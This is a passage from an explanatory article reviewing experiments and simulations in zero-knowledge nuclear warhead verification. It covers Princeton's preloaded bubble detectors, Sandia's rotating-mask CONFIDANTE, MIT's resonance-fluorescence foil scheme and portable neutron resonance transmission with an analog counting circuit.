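| One steel cube removed | 87.80 | 3 × 10^−16 |
| One steel cube replaced by aluminium | 17.88 | 0.013 |

The genuine pattern passed comfortably, since a genuine item would do worse almost half the time. The first three fakes failed beyond any dispute.

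The last fake is harder to judge. By the paper's figures, two inches of steel remove about 69% of the neutrons from the beam and two inches of aluminium about 47%, so the swap changed only part of the image, and not by much. If a treaty allowed a 5% rate of false alarms, inspectors would reject any item with a T above 14.1 and would have caught this fake. At a 1% rate, the limit would be 18.5 and the fake would have passed. Philippe and colleagues concede that the verdict depends on what the two sides have agreed, and recommend a tighter criterion or repeated tests.

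By a rough calculation, if a T of 17.88 is typical for this fake, it would pass the 5% test about a third of the time. A host who hid one such fake among ten items would then have about a 40% chance of escaping detection in one round and 6% in three, including the chance that the inspector's assignment happens to favor the host. But because each round tests all ten items, an honest host would have at least one false alarm in three rounds about 79% of the time, so the two sides would need a stricter limit or an agreed way to retest items that fail. Using more neutrons would help more than repeating the test. Four times as many bubbles should raise T to around 50, which a genuine item would reach less than once in a million measurements.

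An earlier run of the same experiment gave similar results. In *Experimental Demonstration of a Physical Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, Philippe, Goldston and colleagues used an Nmax of only 154 and detected the three cruder fakes. Single inspections did not always reveal the aluminium cube, so they had to average five. They also found that results varied somewhat from day to day.

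### Steps the experiment skipped

The test used one orientation, one neutron energy and no nuclear material. Every fake was measured with detectors preloaded for the genuine pattern. Nobody tested the cheat of preloading a second set of detectors to match the fake, which the inspector's random choice is meant to defeat. The detectors also responded to neutrons down to 1 MeV, whereas the 2014 simulations counted only those above 10 MeV, so more scattered neutrons contributed to the image.

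The total of 1,191 bubbles came from ten separate fillings of about 120 each, so no detector held that many at once. A real inspection would need many more bubbles per tube or many more tubes. *Advanced Superheated Bubble Detector Test Bench for Zero-Knowledge Warhead Verification* (Labrum, Philippe and Goldston, 2016) describes a turntable and camera, then being built, that would follow each bubble as the tube rotated, with the aim of counting about 1,000.

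The researchers also wanted to study how bubbles age, which bears on whether an inspector could tell preloaded bubbles from new ones, a question Glaser left open in 2014. The 2016 experiment showed that the two kinds add up correctly, but that does not establish whether an inspector could tell them apart. To address this risk, the published protocol gives the inspector the count but forbids any other examination of the detectors until the secret information is gone.

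Princeton University's announcement of the result, *PPPL and Princeton demonstrate a novel physical technique*, lists unresolved questions outside physics, including how to obtain and confirm a reference warhead, how to look after the preloaded detectors so that both sides trust them, and whether anyone could safely fire neutrons at a real warhead where warheads are kept.

### The uranium test that has yet to happen

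The most important omission was the isotopic fake, which has the right shape but contains a different isotope or element in place of a weapon material. In *Zero-Knowledge Differential Isotopic Comparison of Special Nuclear Materials*, Glaser, Philippe and d'Errico (2016) said they were developing the second measurement the protocol needs to detect a change of isotope, which uses slower neutrons.

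Uranium-235 and plutonium-239 split when neutrons of almost any energy hit them, but uranium-238 rarely does so below about 1 MeV. Fission releases neutrons, many of them above 1 MeV. If the beam stays below that energy and the detectors respond only above it, the bubbles come mainly from fission. The host can preload the detectors for this signal just as for an image.

A slow neutron beam is hard to make from a 14 MeV generator. Hepler (2017), in *Moderated DT Neutron Source for Zero-Knowledge Isotopic Differentiation*, simulated a 35 cm stainless steel jacket around the source, with detectors off to the side of the beam. About 94% of the neutrons came out below 1 MeV, and the simulated inspection could distinguish a cube of depleted uranium from one of low-enriched uranium. Glaser, Philippe and colleagues (2018), in *Not So Fast*, extended the simulations to cubes enriched to 93%.

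Work continued slowly after 2020. The Princeton laboratory acquired a new neutron source, EXCALIBUR, which can run in a mode that slows its neutrons. In *Superheated Droplet Detector Response to the Source System for Zero-Knowledge Verification*, Jeon, Gilson and colleagues (2022) measured how far the bubble count fell in that mode, and the drop roughly matched the calculations. If the drop had been smaller, leftover fast neutrons would have masked the signal from fission. But six years after the first announcement, the researchers still described detecting fissile material as a plan. No published test on uranium or plutonium seems to have followed, so the isotope half of the Princeton scheme is supported only by simulation and a check of the beam.

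Meanwhile the group began looking for a better detector, because only about one in 2,500 neutrons crossing a bubble detector in the 2016 experiment made a bubble, and each tube served as one coarse pixel. Jeon and colleagues improved the resolution to a few millimetres by laying the tubes crosswise to the beam. Jeon, Goldston and Glaser (2021), in *Scintillator Coupled with Photographic Film for Application to Zero-knowledge Verification*, tried pressing a scintillator, a material that flashes when neutrons hit it, against photographic film. Shielding half of it dimmed the image there by about 30%, as expected. The material also kept glowing after a minute in sunlight, so users would have to keep it in the dark.

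In *Real-Time Zero-Knowledge-Protocol Radiography for Warhead Verification* (2023), Goldston, Gläser and colleagues proposed eliminating the preload. One beam would pass through the item to a scintillator. A second, unobstructed beam would light an identical scintillator behind a transparency printed with the complement of the expected image. A half-silvered mirror would add the two images before they reached a camera, and a genuine item would produce a uniform image. A simpler version would attach the printed complement to the back of a single scintillator. In *ZERO-KNOWLEDGE PROTOCOL IMAGING FOR FUTURE ARMS CONTROL TREATIES* (2024), Gilbert, Fiedler and colleagues report that a team led by the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, which includes Goldston, has begun laboratory trials of a mask applied directly to the screen. These designs would be faster than bubble detectors and produce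 sharper images, but they need a camera, which the bubble detectors were chosen to avoid. The argument for accepting the camera is that it receives only the masked image.

### Sandia's rotating mask

In the *COGNIZANT Final Summary Report* (2025), Peter Marleau of Sandia National Laboratories argues that preloading is the wrong approach because Princeton's preloads, like the foils in MIT's photon-beam scheme, put a secret inside the equipment. An inspector can't freely examine equipment that contains a secret, so part of the problem with information barriers comes back.

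Sandia's alternative, CONFIDANTE, contains no secret and counts the fast neutrons that plutonium emits on its own, so nothing is fired at the warhead. A single detector sits at the centre of a rotating plastic cylinder with openings, and the two items being compared stand on opposite sides of the cylinder. Each opening is directly opposite solid plastic, so the detector receives neutrons from each part of one item exactly when the plastic blocks those from the same part of the other.

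Suppose an item sends the detector 40 neutrons a minute through an opening and 10 through the plastic. With two identical items, the total is always 50, whichever way the mask is turned. If the second item instead sends 50 and 12, the total varies between 52 and 60 as the mask rotates, so the inspector knows the items differ.

Sandia tested this on plutonium before Princeton had tested its own scheme on any nuclear material. Marleau, Krentz-Wee and Schuster (2018), in *Proof of concept demonstration of CONFIDANTE*, took the device to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, where they joined hollow half-spheres of plutonium oxide to solid plastic half-spheres to make two balls. With both balls facing the detector the same way, the count rate varied no more than chance would explain, and two versions of the chi-squared test gave P values of 0.172 and 0.55. They then turned one ball 90 degrees,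 so that the plutonium was at the bottom, and both P values fell below 0.01.

The amount of data behind these results is unclear. The paper reports 25 hours of measurement for the match and 15 for the mismatch, at about 0.8 neutrons a second. It also reports roughly 16 counts for each degree of rotation, but 25 hours at 0.8 neutrons a second would produce about 200 per degree, and two hours would produce 16. Either way, the measurements were slow, which is a drawback if a treaty covers thousands of warheads.

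From 48 hours of data on the mismatched balls, the researchers reconstructed an image showing where one had more plutonium than the other. An honest host who placed a warhead crookedly would therefore give away part of its shape. The researchers suggest not recording the angle of the mask, because the test needs only the spread of the counts and an image can't be reconstructed without the angles.

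A second version has a spherical mask, 3D-printed in polycarbonate. Krentz-Wee (2020) chose this shape after simulating several others in *Application of Fast-neutron Time-encoded Imaging for Warhead Verification*. This version could distinguish radioactive sources whose diameters differed by more than 5 cm, which is still coarse.

Sandia has since continued this work with much simpler electronics. In the procedure Marleau describes, inspectors may open the machine and check it with a trusted neutron source at a distance they choose. The host then sets the mask to a series of positions. At each one, a simple counter runs for an agreed time and raises an alarm if the total is above a maximum or below a minimum. To test this, the team moved pairs of small sources in circles to imitate larger objects. In matching pairs, both sources traced rings of the same radius (5, 10 or 15 cm). In mismatched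 pairs, one ring was 2 cm wider. Sweany, Marleau and colleagues (2025), in *Demonstration and Concept of Operations for a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Passive Imaging Measurement*, report that over twenty trials the alarm rates for mismatched pairs agreed with their model's predictions.

In this procedure, inspectors see only whether the alarm has gone off, not the counts. The 2018 paper was less restrictive, suggesting that they might watch the data come in. Marleau acknowledges that when the detector is large compared with the openings, the total varies slightly even for identical items, and data saved from many repeated measurements might reveal design information. A more basic limit is that a steady count rate hides an item's shape but not how strongly it emits neutrons, and the agreed minimum and maximum have to fall on either side of that rate. Sweany and colleagues claim protection only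 for "sensitive geometrical information".

In August 2025 the Sandia team took CONFIDANTE and COGNIZANT, its gamma-ray counterpart, to the Pantex plant in Texas, where the United States assembles and dismantles its warheads. They measured two Nuclear Explosive-Like Assemblies, test objects without high explosives or electrical parts. Marleau reports correct results for both a matching and a mismatched comparison, in fast neutrons and in two gamma-ray energy ranges, one suited to plutonium and the other to uranium. Because there were only two objects, at least one of those comparisons presumably combined separate measurements on a computer. The team had planned, if no identical pair was available, to measure one object twice and add the results with the mask positions offset by half a turn.

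## How can a photon beam and a secret foil expose a swapped isotope?

The Princeton group's remedy for isotopic fakes is a slower neutron beam, which it has tried on uranium only in simulations. Vavrek, Henderson and Danagoulian (2018) pointed out in *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* that the Sandia team had not shown that its rotating mask could reject another neutron source of similar shape and strength.

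*Physical cryptographic verification of nuclear warheads* (Kemp, Danagoulian and colleagues, 2016), from a group at MIT, proposed a scheme based on a signal that differs between isotopes. A beam of high-energy photons (X-rays) is sent through the item, and the photons that emerge hit an encrypting foil whose exact composition only the host knows. Detectors then measure the foil's glow rather than the item itself.

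### Photons that go missing

The scheme relies on nuclear resonance fluorescence. A nucleus can take on only certain amounts of extra energy. If a photon carries one of those amounts, the nucleus can absorb it and almost immediately re-emit the energy as a new photon, usually in another direction. The permitted energies depend on the nucleus's numbers of protons and neutrons, so two isotopes of the same element absorb photons of different energies. Uranium-238 has strong resonances at 2.176, 2.209 and 2.245 MeV. Aluminium has one at 2.212 MeV, and lead has none below 2.3 MeV.

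An accelerator makes the beam by driving electrons into a metal plate, where they slow down and give off photons of every energy up to their own. When the beam crosses an item containing uranium-238, the uranium removes photons at its resonances and leaves narrow gaps in an otherwise smooth spectrum. The gaps are deeper when the beam crosses more uranium-238.

The gaps are too narrow to measure directly. Each is about 1 electronvolt wide, while a good germanium detector blurs energies over about 1,000 electronvolts. Even a gap with no photons left in it would lower the reading by only a tenth of a percent.

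The foil avoids this problem because it contains the same isotopes as the warhead. Uranium-238 in the foil glows when it absorbs photons of the same energies that uranium-238 in the item removes, so the foil glows less when the item contains more uranium-238. If the host replaced the uranium with lead, the gaps at those energies would vanish and the foil would glow more brightly. Thick lead shields separate the item from the detectors, so nearly all the resonance photons the detectors record come from the foil.

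The detectors record a single number per measurement instead of an image. *Reconstructions of Single Pixel X-Ray Transforms with Applications in Nuclear-Disarmament Verification* (Fichtlscherer, Kemp and Brandt, 2026) gives two reasons: germanium detectors are large and expensive, and a masked image can leak information if something in the beam line is out of place, whereas a single number contains no outline. Because one number gives little information about shape, the inspector has to ask for measurements from several random angles.

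### One equation with two unknowns

Vavrek and colleagues set out the arithmetic for a simplified case, in which the item and the foil are flat slabs of one isotope. Let N be the number of photons in the beam at a resonance, D the thickness of the item and μ the strength with which the material absorbs photons of that energy. The number that reaches the foil is

N × e^(−μD).

The foil absorbs some of these, and some of the photons it gives off reach a detector. Let F(X) be the fraction that ends up as counts, where X is the thickness of the foil. F grows with X and then levels off, because photons from deep inside a thick foil cannot get out. The count is therefore

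count = N × e^(−μD) × F(X).

If 10,000 photons at the resonance energy enter an item that lets 40% of them through, and the foil turns 30% of those into counts, the total is 1,200. An item that lets 60% through and a foil that converts 20% also produce 1,200. Real detectors record a far smaller share, but the same reasoning applies. An inspector who doesn't know which foil was used can't tell which of these items was in the beam.

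The inspector can still compare two items measured with the same foil, because F(X) is the same in both counts and cancels out when one is divided by the other:

count 1 / count 2 = e^(−μ(D1 − D2)).

If the items are identical, the ratio is 1 for any foil. If the host swaps an item that lets 40% through for one that lets 60% through, the count rises from 1,200 to 1,800. As with Alice's marbles, a mismatch reveals the size of the difference. A host would be unwise to measure two types of warhead with the same foil, because the inspector could work out how much more of an isotope one contains than the other.

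The foil must not change between measurements. In this example, the substitute item would give 1,200 and pass if the 20% foil were behind it. Vavrek and colleagues suggest that the two sides hold the foil in joint custody. The inspector can confirm that the foil contains the agreed isotopes because their lines appear in the recorded spectrum.

Danagoulian's lecture slides, *Nuclear Disarmament Verification via Resonant Phenomena*, divide the rest of the equipment between the host and the inspector. The host supplies the items and the foil, and the inspector can look at the foil. The inspector supplies the detectors and their electronics, which the host may check. Both sides are responsible for the reference item. Unlike Princeton's bubble detectors, these detectors use electronics, but they record only the signal that the foil has already masked.

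The 2018 paper, however, says that the scheme is not zero-knowledge, because the inspector sees the whole masked spectrum and not just a verdict. Using simulations, *Estimating warhead design properties from multiple resonances in physical cryptographic warhead verification* (Collins, 2018) found that an inspector who combines several peaks may be able to estimate what is in the item.

### Simulated swaps of plutonium

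Kemp and colleagues at MIT tested the idea on a computer model of a simplified Soviet warhead. They based the model on the Black Sea experiment of 1989, when the Soviet Union let American scientists measure the gamma rays from one of its weapons. They compared it with versions in which a fake material replaced the weapons-grade plutonium.

In Danagoulian's slides, the strongest discrepancy was 107 standard deviations (σ) for a fake that replaced the plutonium with uranium-238, and 14.6σ for one that replaced it with fuel-grade plutonium, which contains more plutonium-240. Particle physicists usually require 5σ before they announce a discovery, so both fakes would clearly have failed. The second result is more impressive because both materials are plutonium, and a simple X-ray image would hardly distinguish them.

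In a master's thesis from the same year, *Monte Carlo simulations of a physical cryptographic warhead verification protocol*, Vavrek also found that realistic measuring times would reveal a swap to reactor-grade plutonium or depleted uranium. Murphy reports that a pair of 21-second measurements would expose a standard set of fakes with a probability above 99.9%. That result depends heavily on the strength of the beam, and the group's accelerator was much weaker than such short times require.

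### Uranium, lead and an old accelerator

Vavrek and colleagues then built the apparatus at MIT's High Voltage Research Laboratory. Their reference item, a stand-in for a warhead, was 3.18 mm of depleted uranium, which is almost all uranium-238, between two 19 mm layers of plastic that represented the explosives. In the fake, 5.29 mm of lead replaced the uranium. By the paper's figures, the two had the same mass per unit area to within 1%, so that ordinary X-ray absorption would be nearly equal.

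Electrons of 2.52 MeV struck a thin gold plate backed by copper and produced the photon beam. The beam passed through the item and hit the foil, which was 3.18 mm of depleted uranium followed by 63.5 mm of aluminium. Three germanium detectors stood about 45 cm from the foil. The researchers had set the accelerator to 2.6 MeV and found afterwards that its voltage reading was about 3% too high. That error cuts the number of photons at the resonances by 10% or more, but the energy stayed steady throughout the runs, so comparisons between items were still fair.

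For each item the researchers added up the count rates of six uranium peaks and called the sum T. They left out the 2.209 MeV peak because it overlaps with aluminium's. They then calculated the discrepancy ν between an inspected item and the reference item:

ν = (T_inspected − T_reference) / √(δ_inspected² + δ_reference²),

where each δ is the uncertainty in the corresponding T. For a genuine item ν should scatter around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. A large positive value means that uranium is missing. In the first test T was 87.9 ± 4.6 for the reference item and 140.8 ± 4.8 for the lead fake, so the difference of 52.9 was nearly eight times its uncertainty of 6.6.

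The seven runs used two reference items, the second with twice as much uranium as the first. Each fake was compared with the reference item of the same thickness. Exposure here is the beam current multiplied by the time each detector was able to record, added up over all three detectors.

| Run | Exposure (µA·h) | T | ν, uranium | ν, aluminium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thin reference item | 50.0 | 87.9 | – | – |
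| Thin fake, all lead | 67.5 | 140.8 | 7.9 | −0.05 |
| Thin genuine item, next day | 61.0 | 99.4 | 1.7 | 0.76 |
| Thin fake, all lead, repeated | 54.8 | 153.4 | 9.8 | 1.7 |
| Thick reference item | 53.7 | 59.0 | – | – |
| Thick fake, all lead | 42.9 | 109.9 | 10.7 | 0.25 |
| Thick fake, half lead | 73.7 | 84.6 | 4.6 | 1.9 |

Each run took about an hour. With the alarm set at ν = 3, which a genuine item would set off by chance about once in 370 measurements, all four fakes failed and the genuine item passed. With the alarm set at 5, the half-lead fake would also have passed. The aluminium stayed the same throughout, so its column serves as a control, and no value there exceeded 2.

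Away from the resonances, the genuine items and the fakes had almost the same spectra. In the comparison that gave 10.7σ, the total counts between 1 and 2 MeV differed by only 5%. An ordinary X-ray measurement would probably have missed the swap.

Vavrek and colleagues attribute the genuine item's 1.7 mainly to changes in the beam from one day to the next, and the table supports this explanation. The uranium signal of the repeated lead fake also rose, by 9% against 13% for the genuine item. When the two repeats are compared with each other instead of with the first day's reference, the lead fake differs by about 8σ, much as it did the first time, so the 9.8 in the table is probably inflated. The drift would be a bigger problem in a longer measurement, because random error shrinks as counts accumulate but a real shift in the beam does not. With four times the exposure, a 13% shift would give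 a ν of about 3.4, and a genuine warhead would set off the alarm. An inspection would have to measure the reference item again each day, or use something like the aluminium peak to correct for the beam.

*Validation of Geant4's G4NRF module against nuclear resonance fluorescence data* (Vavrek, Henderson and Danagoulian, 2018), in which the same researchers reused the data to check their simulation software, lists the thin uranium plate as 3.72 mm thick, not 3.18 mm. If so, the uranium was about 17% heavier than the lead that replaced it, far from a match within 1%. This can't explain the result, though, because a difference in ordinary absorption would have raised the whole spectrum. The whole spectrum differed by about 2% between items measured on the same day, while the uranium peaks rose by 60%.

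The experiment swapped one element for another but did not test a swap between isotopes of the same element, which is the harder test in the simulations. Because it used flat plates, it also provided no evidence about shape.

### How long a real warhead would take

Real warheads are thicker than these plates and let fewer photons through. The isotopes of interest, uranium-235 and plutonium-239, also have resonances two to five times weaker than those of uranium-238. Vavrek and colleagues calculated the exposure needed to detect a complete swap to lead at 5σ for several simplified warhead models from the open literature. The table converts four of these exposures into measurement times for the MIT apparatus, with three detectors and a 25 µA beam, and for the dedicated facility they propose, with thirty detectors and a 5 mA beam from a commercial accelerator, at a cost of about $5 million.

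| Model and isotope measured | Exposure (µA·h, all detectors) | MIT apparatus | Proposed facility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compact, uranium-235 | 150 | 2 hours | 4 seconds |
| Compact, plutonium-239 | 3,500 | 2 days | 1.4 minutes |
| Thick, uranium-235 | 40,000 | 3 weeks | 16 minutes |
| Thick, plutonium-239 | 800,000 | 15 months | 5 hours |

These times assume that the detectors can record continuously, but a germanium detector needs a moment to process each photon and misses others that arrive meanwhile. According to an estimate in the paper's appendix, the detectors would be unavailable about 90% of the time with a 5 mA beam and a compact warhead, so the 1.4 minutes would become about 14. A thick warhead blocks more of the beam, so less time should be lost, but if the same fraction were lost, five hours would become two days. The researchers suggest more and smaller detectors, better shielding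 or faster electronics. The 2018 paper concludes that a dedicated facility could confirm a warhead in less than an hour, but Vavrek (2019), in a doctoral thesis on the same work, says "on the order of hours", which seems the safer figure.

Errors in the physics model matter less, because they would lengthen a measurement slightly rather than tenfold. The follow-up study found that the simulations predicted 15–20% more uranium counts than the detectors recorded, but predicted the ratios between peaks to within about 4%.

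The choice of fake matters more. Every measurement time in the table is for a lead fake, and lead has none of the relevant resonances. In the 2016 simulations, the discrepancy for fuel-grade plutonium was about a seventh of that for uranium-238. If the two simulated exposures were equal, a fuel-grade fake would need roughly fifty times as long to reach the same significance, because significance grows with the square root of exposure. For the compact plutonium model, that is more than an hour even with detectors that never miss a photon.

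The host would also have to accept the radiation dose to its warhead. The thin reference item received about 30 gray in an hour at MIT. Scaling that dose in proportion to the beam gives about 30,000 gray for the hardest case in the table, but this estimate is crude because a thick warhead absorbs the beam differently from a thin plate. Adding detectors lowers the dose by counting more of the foil's photons for each photon that crosses the warhead. Partly dismantling the warhead first would also shorten the measurement.

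Danagoulian has since pursued resonances that need no high-energy photon beam, and the apparatus that Kowitt and colleagues describe finds them with neutrons.

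## Can low-energy neutrons do the same with simpler equipment?

The photon scheme measures an item indirectly, through the glow of a foil, because the gaps uranium leaves in a photon beam are too narrow for a detector to resolve. Uranium and plutonium also leave gaps in a beam of slow neutrons, and a fairly simple detector can measure those directly.

The neutrons in this method carry about 1 to 100 electronvolts (eV), compared with 14 million eV for the Princeton group's. As with photons, heavy nuclei absorb them at energies that differ from isotope to isotope. Uranium-235 has strong resonances at 3.6 and 8.8 eV, uranium-238 at 6.7 and 20.9 eV, and plutonium-239 at 7.8 eV. Physicists call the method neutron resonance transmission analysis and have used it on nuclear fuel and archaeological finds.

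These neutrons are also slow enough to time. If the source fires in short pulses, each neutron's arrival time gives its energy:

E = ½ m (d / t)²,

where m is the neutron's mass, d the distance from source to detector and t the time of flight. Over 2.57 metres, a 1 eV neutron takes about 185 microseconds (µs) and a 10 eV neutron about 58. Plotted against arrival time, the counts form a smooth curve with a dip at each absorbed energy. The plutonium dips are about 0.3 eV wide, and timing can separate energies less than 1 eV apart. Because timing shows the dips directly, the encrypting foil only has to mask them.

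Slow neutrons, however, can't get through a whole warhead. Explosives contain hydrogen, which scatters them so strongly that, by one published estimate, only about one in a thousand would emerge. The host would therefore have to take the warhead apart and present the pit alone. Jake Hecla and Danagoulian describe a procedure in which the host does this out of the inspector's sight, in a room that nothing can enter or leave, and puts the pit in a marked box and everything else in an unmarked one. The inspector then checks the unmarked box with a Geiger counter to make sure it contains no radioactive material. The neutron measurement confirms only the pit, so confidence that the pit came from the warhead depends on how well both sides control the room.

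### From simulated plutonium to molybdenum

Hecla and Danagoulian introduced the scheme in 2018 with simulations. In the simulations, they placed a plutonium mask next to the pit and shaped it so that every path through the two crossed the same total thickness. The mask serves the same purpose as the preload in a bubble detector. Scattered neutrons kept the image from being perfectly even, but a flat plate of the same thickness produced the same pattern.

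They then replaced the weapons-grade pit with one of reactor-grade plutonium, which contains more of the heavier isotopes and so has deeper dips near 4.2 and 8.5 eV. About 100,000 neutrons were enough to reject this fake at 5σ. They estimated that a research reactor could supply that many in a fraction of a second and a small cyclotron in about 12 seconds.

To hide the pit's isotopes, the host adds a slab of plutonium of undisclosed composition. The inspector can work out the average composition of everything in the beam but can't tell how much of each isotope belongs to the pit. Hecla and Danagoulian give the width of the remaining uncertainty as

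(slab thickness / thickness of pit and mask) × (highest − lowest possible purity of the slab).

In the example, the slab is 2 cm thick, and the pit and mask together are 5 cm. If the slab's plutonium-239 content can be anywhere from 41% to about 98%, the uncertainty is 0.4 × 57, or roughly 23 percentage points. In the simulation, pits with 70%, 78% and 93% plutonium-239 gave matching spectra when paired with suitable slabs.

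Engel and Danagoulian (2019), in *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances*, tested a simpler version experimentally. They dropped the image and the shaped mask, using a single detector to measure the whole beam and a stack of flat metal plates as the encrypting foil. An accelerator at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute in New York State produced neutrons by firing electrons at tantalum. An inch of polyethylene slowed the neutrons, and a lithium glass detector 15 metres away timed their arrival.

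The researchers had no plutonium, so molybdenum stood in for plutonium-239 and tungsten for plutonium-240. Their reference item was a cylinder 30 mm long, of which 27 mm was molybdenum and 3 mm tungsten, to imitate the 90:10 mixture in weapons-grade plutonium. They measured each object for about five minutes and compared the two spectra bin by bin:

χ² = Σ (c₀ − c₁)² / (c₀ + c₁),

where c₀ and c₁ are the counts in the same energy bin for the reference item and the inspected item. For identical items, the roughly 1,200 bins should total about 1,200.

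An identical cylinder scored 1,140, which chance alone would exceed 94% of the time. It passed even though the researchers had taken it out and put it back between measurements, and in one case had restarted the accelerator. A cylinder of half molybdenum and half tungsten scored 5,491, and one with the proportions reversed scored 10,957, so both failed by wide margins. The researchers also tested a geometric fake, a box with the same metals along the beam. It passed head-on but failed when they turned it.

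The mixtures were crude, but the first is a reasonable imitation of the cheat that worries people most, swapping in reactor-grade plutonium. The paper puts reactor-grade plutonium at about 40% isotopes other than plutonium-239, and the fake was 50% tungsten. Simulations based on the measured data suggested that pairs of five-minute runs would catch the same swap in plutonium. Genuine pits could also differ because plutonium-241 decays into americium, though Engel and Danagoulian calculate that this should cause no false alarms between pits made less than ten years apart. They make more cautious claims about secrecy than the 2018 paper does, and say they are not claiming a zero-knowledge proof.

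### Down to two metres

Few treaty sites will have a 60 MeV accelerator and a 15-metre beamline. A simulation in *Feasibility study of a compact Neutron Resonance Transmission Analysis instrument* (Engel, Klein and Danagoulian, 2019) indicated that a small deuterium-tritium generator, the type the Princeton group uses, could replace the accelerator if a moderator slowed its neutrons. Klein, Naqvi and colleagues, including Robert Goldston of the Princeton group, then built such an instrument and described it in *Neutron Resonance Transmission Analysis with a Compact Deuterium-Tritium Neutron Generator* (2020).

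Shortening the path makes timing harder. A generator's pulse lasts a few microseconds, so each neutron's exact departure time is unknown, and this matters more over a short flight. Klein and colleagues put their detector 2.6 metres away and had a timing uncertainty of 1.4 µs. This blurred the energy by only 0.02 eV at 1 eV but by 5.3 eV at 50 eV, so the instrument was useful only up to about 50 eV. Moving the detector back would sharpen the energies, but fewer neutrons would reach it and slow neutrons would be more likely to overlap with the next pulse. The generator fired every 200 µs, so even at 2.6 metres, neutrons below about 0.75 eV were still in flight when the next pulse left and would have been recorded as faster ones. A sheet of cadmium in the beam absorbed them.

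In runs of ten minutes to two hours, silver, indium, tungsten and depleted uranium each showed dips where the nuclear data predicted them. Mixtures were harder to analyze because uranium-238's dip at 20.9 eV merged with tungsten's at 18.8 and 21.1 eV. An inspector looking for uranium-238 behind tungsten would have to rely on uranium-238's dip at 6.7 eV instead.

In *Isotopic Measurements of SNM using a Portable Neutron Resonance Transmission System* (2026), Zalavadia, Klein and colleagues at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory shortened the path to 2 metres and moved on to weapon-usable material. SNM is special nuclear material, meaning plutonium and enriched uranium. They used a generator with a shorter pulse and surrounded it with lead, which multiplies fast neutrons and raised the useful output by nearly half. They measured each object for an hour and its empty casing, or a substitute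 for it, for another hour, then fitted the whole spectrum with standard software.

| Object | Isotope | Fitted share | True share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly enriched uranium | Uranium-235 | 94.6 ± 4.8% | 93.2% |
| Reactor-grade plutonium | Plutonium-239 | 77.0 ± 5.7% | 80.7% |
| Reactor-grade plutonium | Plutonium-240 | 23.0 ± 1.4% | 18.5% |

The uranium result is valuable because uranium is harder than plutonium to confirm by other means. Uranium's gamma rays are weak and the metal absorbs most of them, so an ordinary detector picks up only those from near the surface, whereas neutrons cross the whole piece. The fit was less accurate for quantities. It put the mass of uranium about 25% too low, and its estimate of the plutonium-240 share was off by more than three times the stated uncertainty. Even so, the measured ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 (0.30) and the true ratio (0.23)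 were both well above 0.1, the Trilateral Initiative's upper limit for weapons-grade material.

This would worry a host, because if a portable machine can measure the enrichment of a uranium foil to within a few percentage points, an inspector who sees the spectrum of a real pit could do the same. The defences are to use an encrypting foil or to avoid recording the spectrum at all. Engel and Danagoulian had already suggested limiting the data mechanically, with a spinning shutter that blocks every neutron outside an agreed range of energies. The 2026 experiment by Kowitt and colleagues limits the data electronically.

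### A circuit of 500 parts

Earlier versions of the method fed the detector's signal to a digitizer and a computer. Kowitt and colleagues replaced both with about 500 separate components, mostly resistors, capacitors, diodes and transistors. The parts are about a centimetre in size and many are common models, so either side can X-ray them, cut them open or test them on a bench against the agreed circuit diagram. The circuit has no software and no memory beyond a running total.

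It works as follows:

1. When the neutron pulse ends, a steady current starts to charge a capacitor. Its voltage rises in proportion to time, so it serves as a clock.
2. Two comparators watch this voltage. One switches when the voltage reaches a level that marks the start of the agreed time window, and the other at the level that marks its end. The operators set both levels beforehand by turning adjustable resistors, using an oscilloscope that they then disconnect. The settings are accurate to about 10 billionths of a second.
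3. Outside the window, a transistor short-circuits the detector's signal to ground. Inside the window, the signal passes through an amplifier.
4. The next stage accepts only pulses of the height that a neutron produces in lithium glass, which removes most gamma rays.
5. A chain of switches counts the accepted pulses and shows the total as a binary number on a row of 16 lights. Someone times the run with a stopwatch.

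Only the 15 components of the gated amplifier in step 3 carry the full signal from the detector, so a host would examine them most closely. Everything after them handles only pulses from inside the window.

The circuit limits what the inspector sees but does not disguise it. The foil does that, and Kowitt and colleagues made theirs from strips of uranium enriched to 19.8%. Marleau's objection to equipment that contains a secret therefore still applies, although here the secret is a passive piece of metal.

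### Enriched against depleted uranium

In the test at the Pacific Northwest laboratory, a uranium foil 0.7 mm thick, enriched to 91.7% and held in a plastic case, stood in for the reference item. The fake was a 2 mm plate of depleted uranium, with a piece of polyethylene to match the hydrogen in the case. Neither the Princeton neutron experiments nor MIT's photon experiment had tried swapping one kind of uranium for another.

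The researchers counted neutrons in two time windows. The first, from 54 to 58 µs, was centred on the 8.8 eV resonance of uranium-235. (A neutron of that energy needs only about 49 µs to fly two metres, so the quoted times seem to include a fixed delay of about 7 µs.) The second, from 95 to 105 µs, covered energies where neither uranium isotope has a resonance. Dividing the first count rate by the second cancels out the strength of the source. It also stops a host from imitating the dip with a material that absorbs neutrons of every energy, because that would lower both rates. The ratio means nothing by itself because the windows differ in length, but it always falls when there is more uranium-235 in the beam.

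| Day | Item | Counts per second, on resonance | Counts per second, off resonance | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 September | Enriched | 0.45 | 1.22 | 0.372 ± 0.024 |
| 2 September | Enriched | 0.45 | 1.23 | 0.366 ± 0.017 |
| 3 September (excluded) | Enriched | 0.46 | 1.18 | 0.388 ± 0.014 |
| 3 September (excluded) | Depleted | 0.59 | 1.30 | 0.453 ± 0.019 |
| 3 September (excluded) | Enriched | 0.55 | 1.40 | 0.390 ± 0.013 |
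| 4 September | Enriched | 0.53 | 1.40 | 0.374 ± 0.010 |
| 4 September | Depleted | 0.63 | 1.30 | 0.482 ± 0.016 |

Averaging the three enriched runs from 2 and 4 September, with more weight on the more precise ones, gives 0.372 ± 0.0081. The difference between the fake and the genuine item, divided by its uncertainty, is

Z = (0.482 − 0.372) / √(0.0081² + 0.016²) = 0.110 / 0.0179 ≈ 6.

Two identical items would differ by that much about once in a billion comparisons. The enriched runs agreed from one day to the next. As a check, the researchers also recorded the full spectra with a digitizer and calculated ratios of 0.362 and 0.489 from them.

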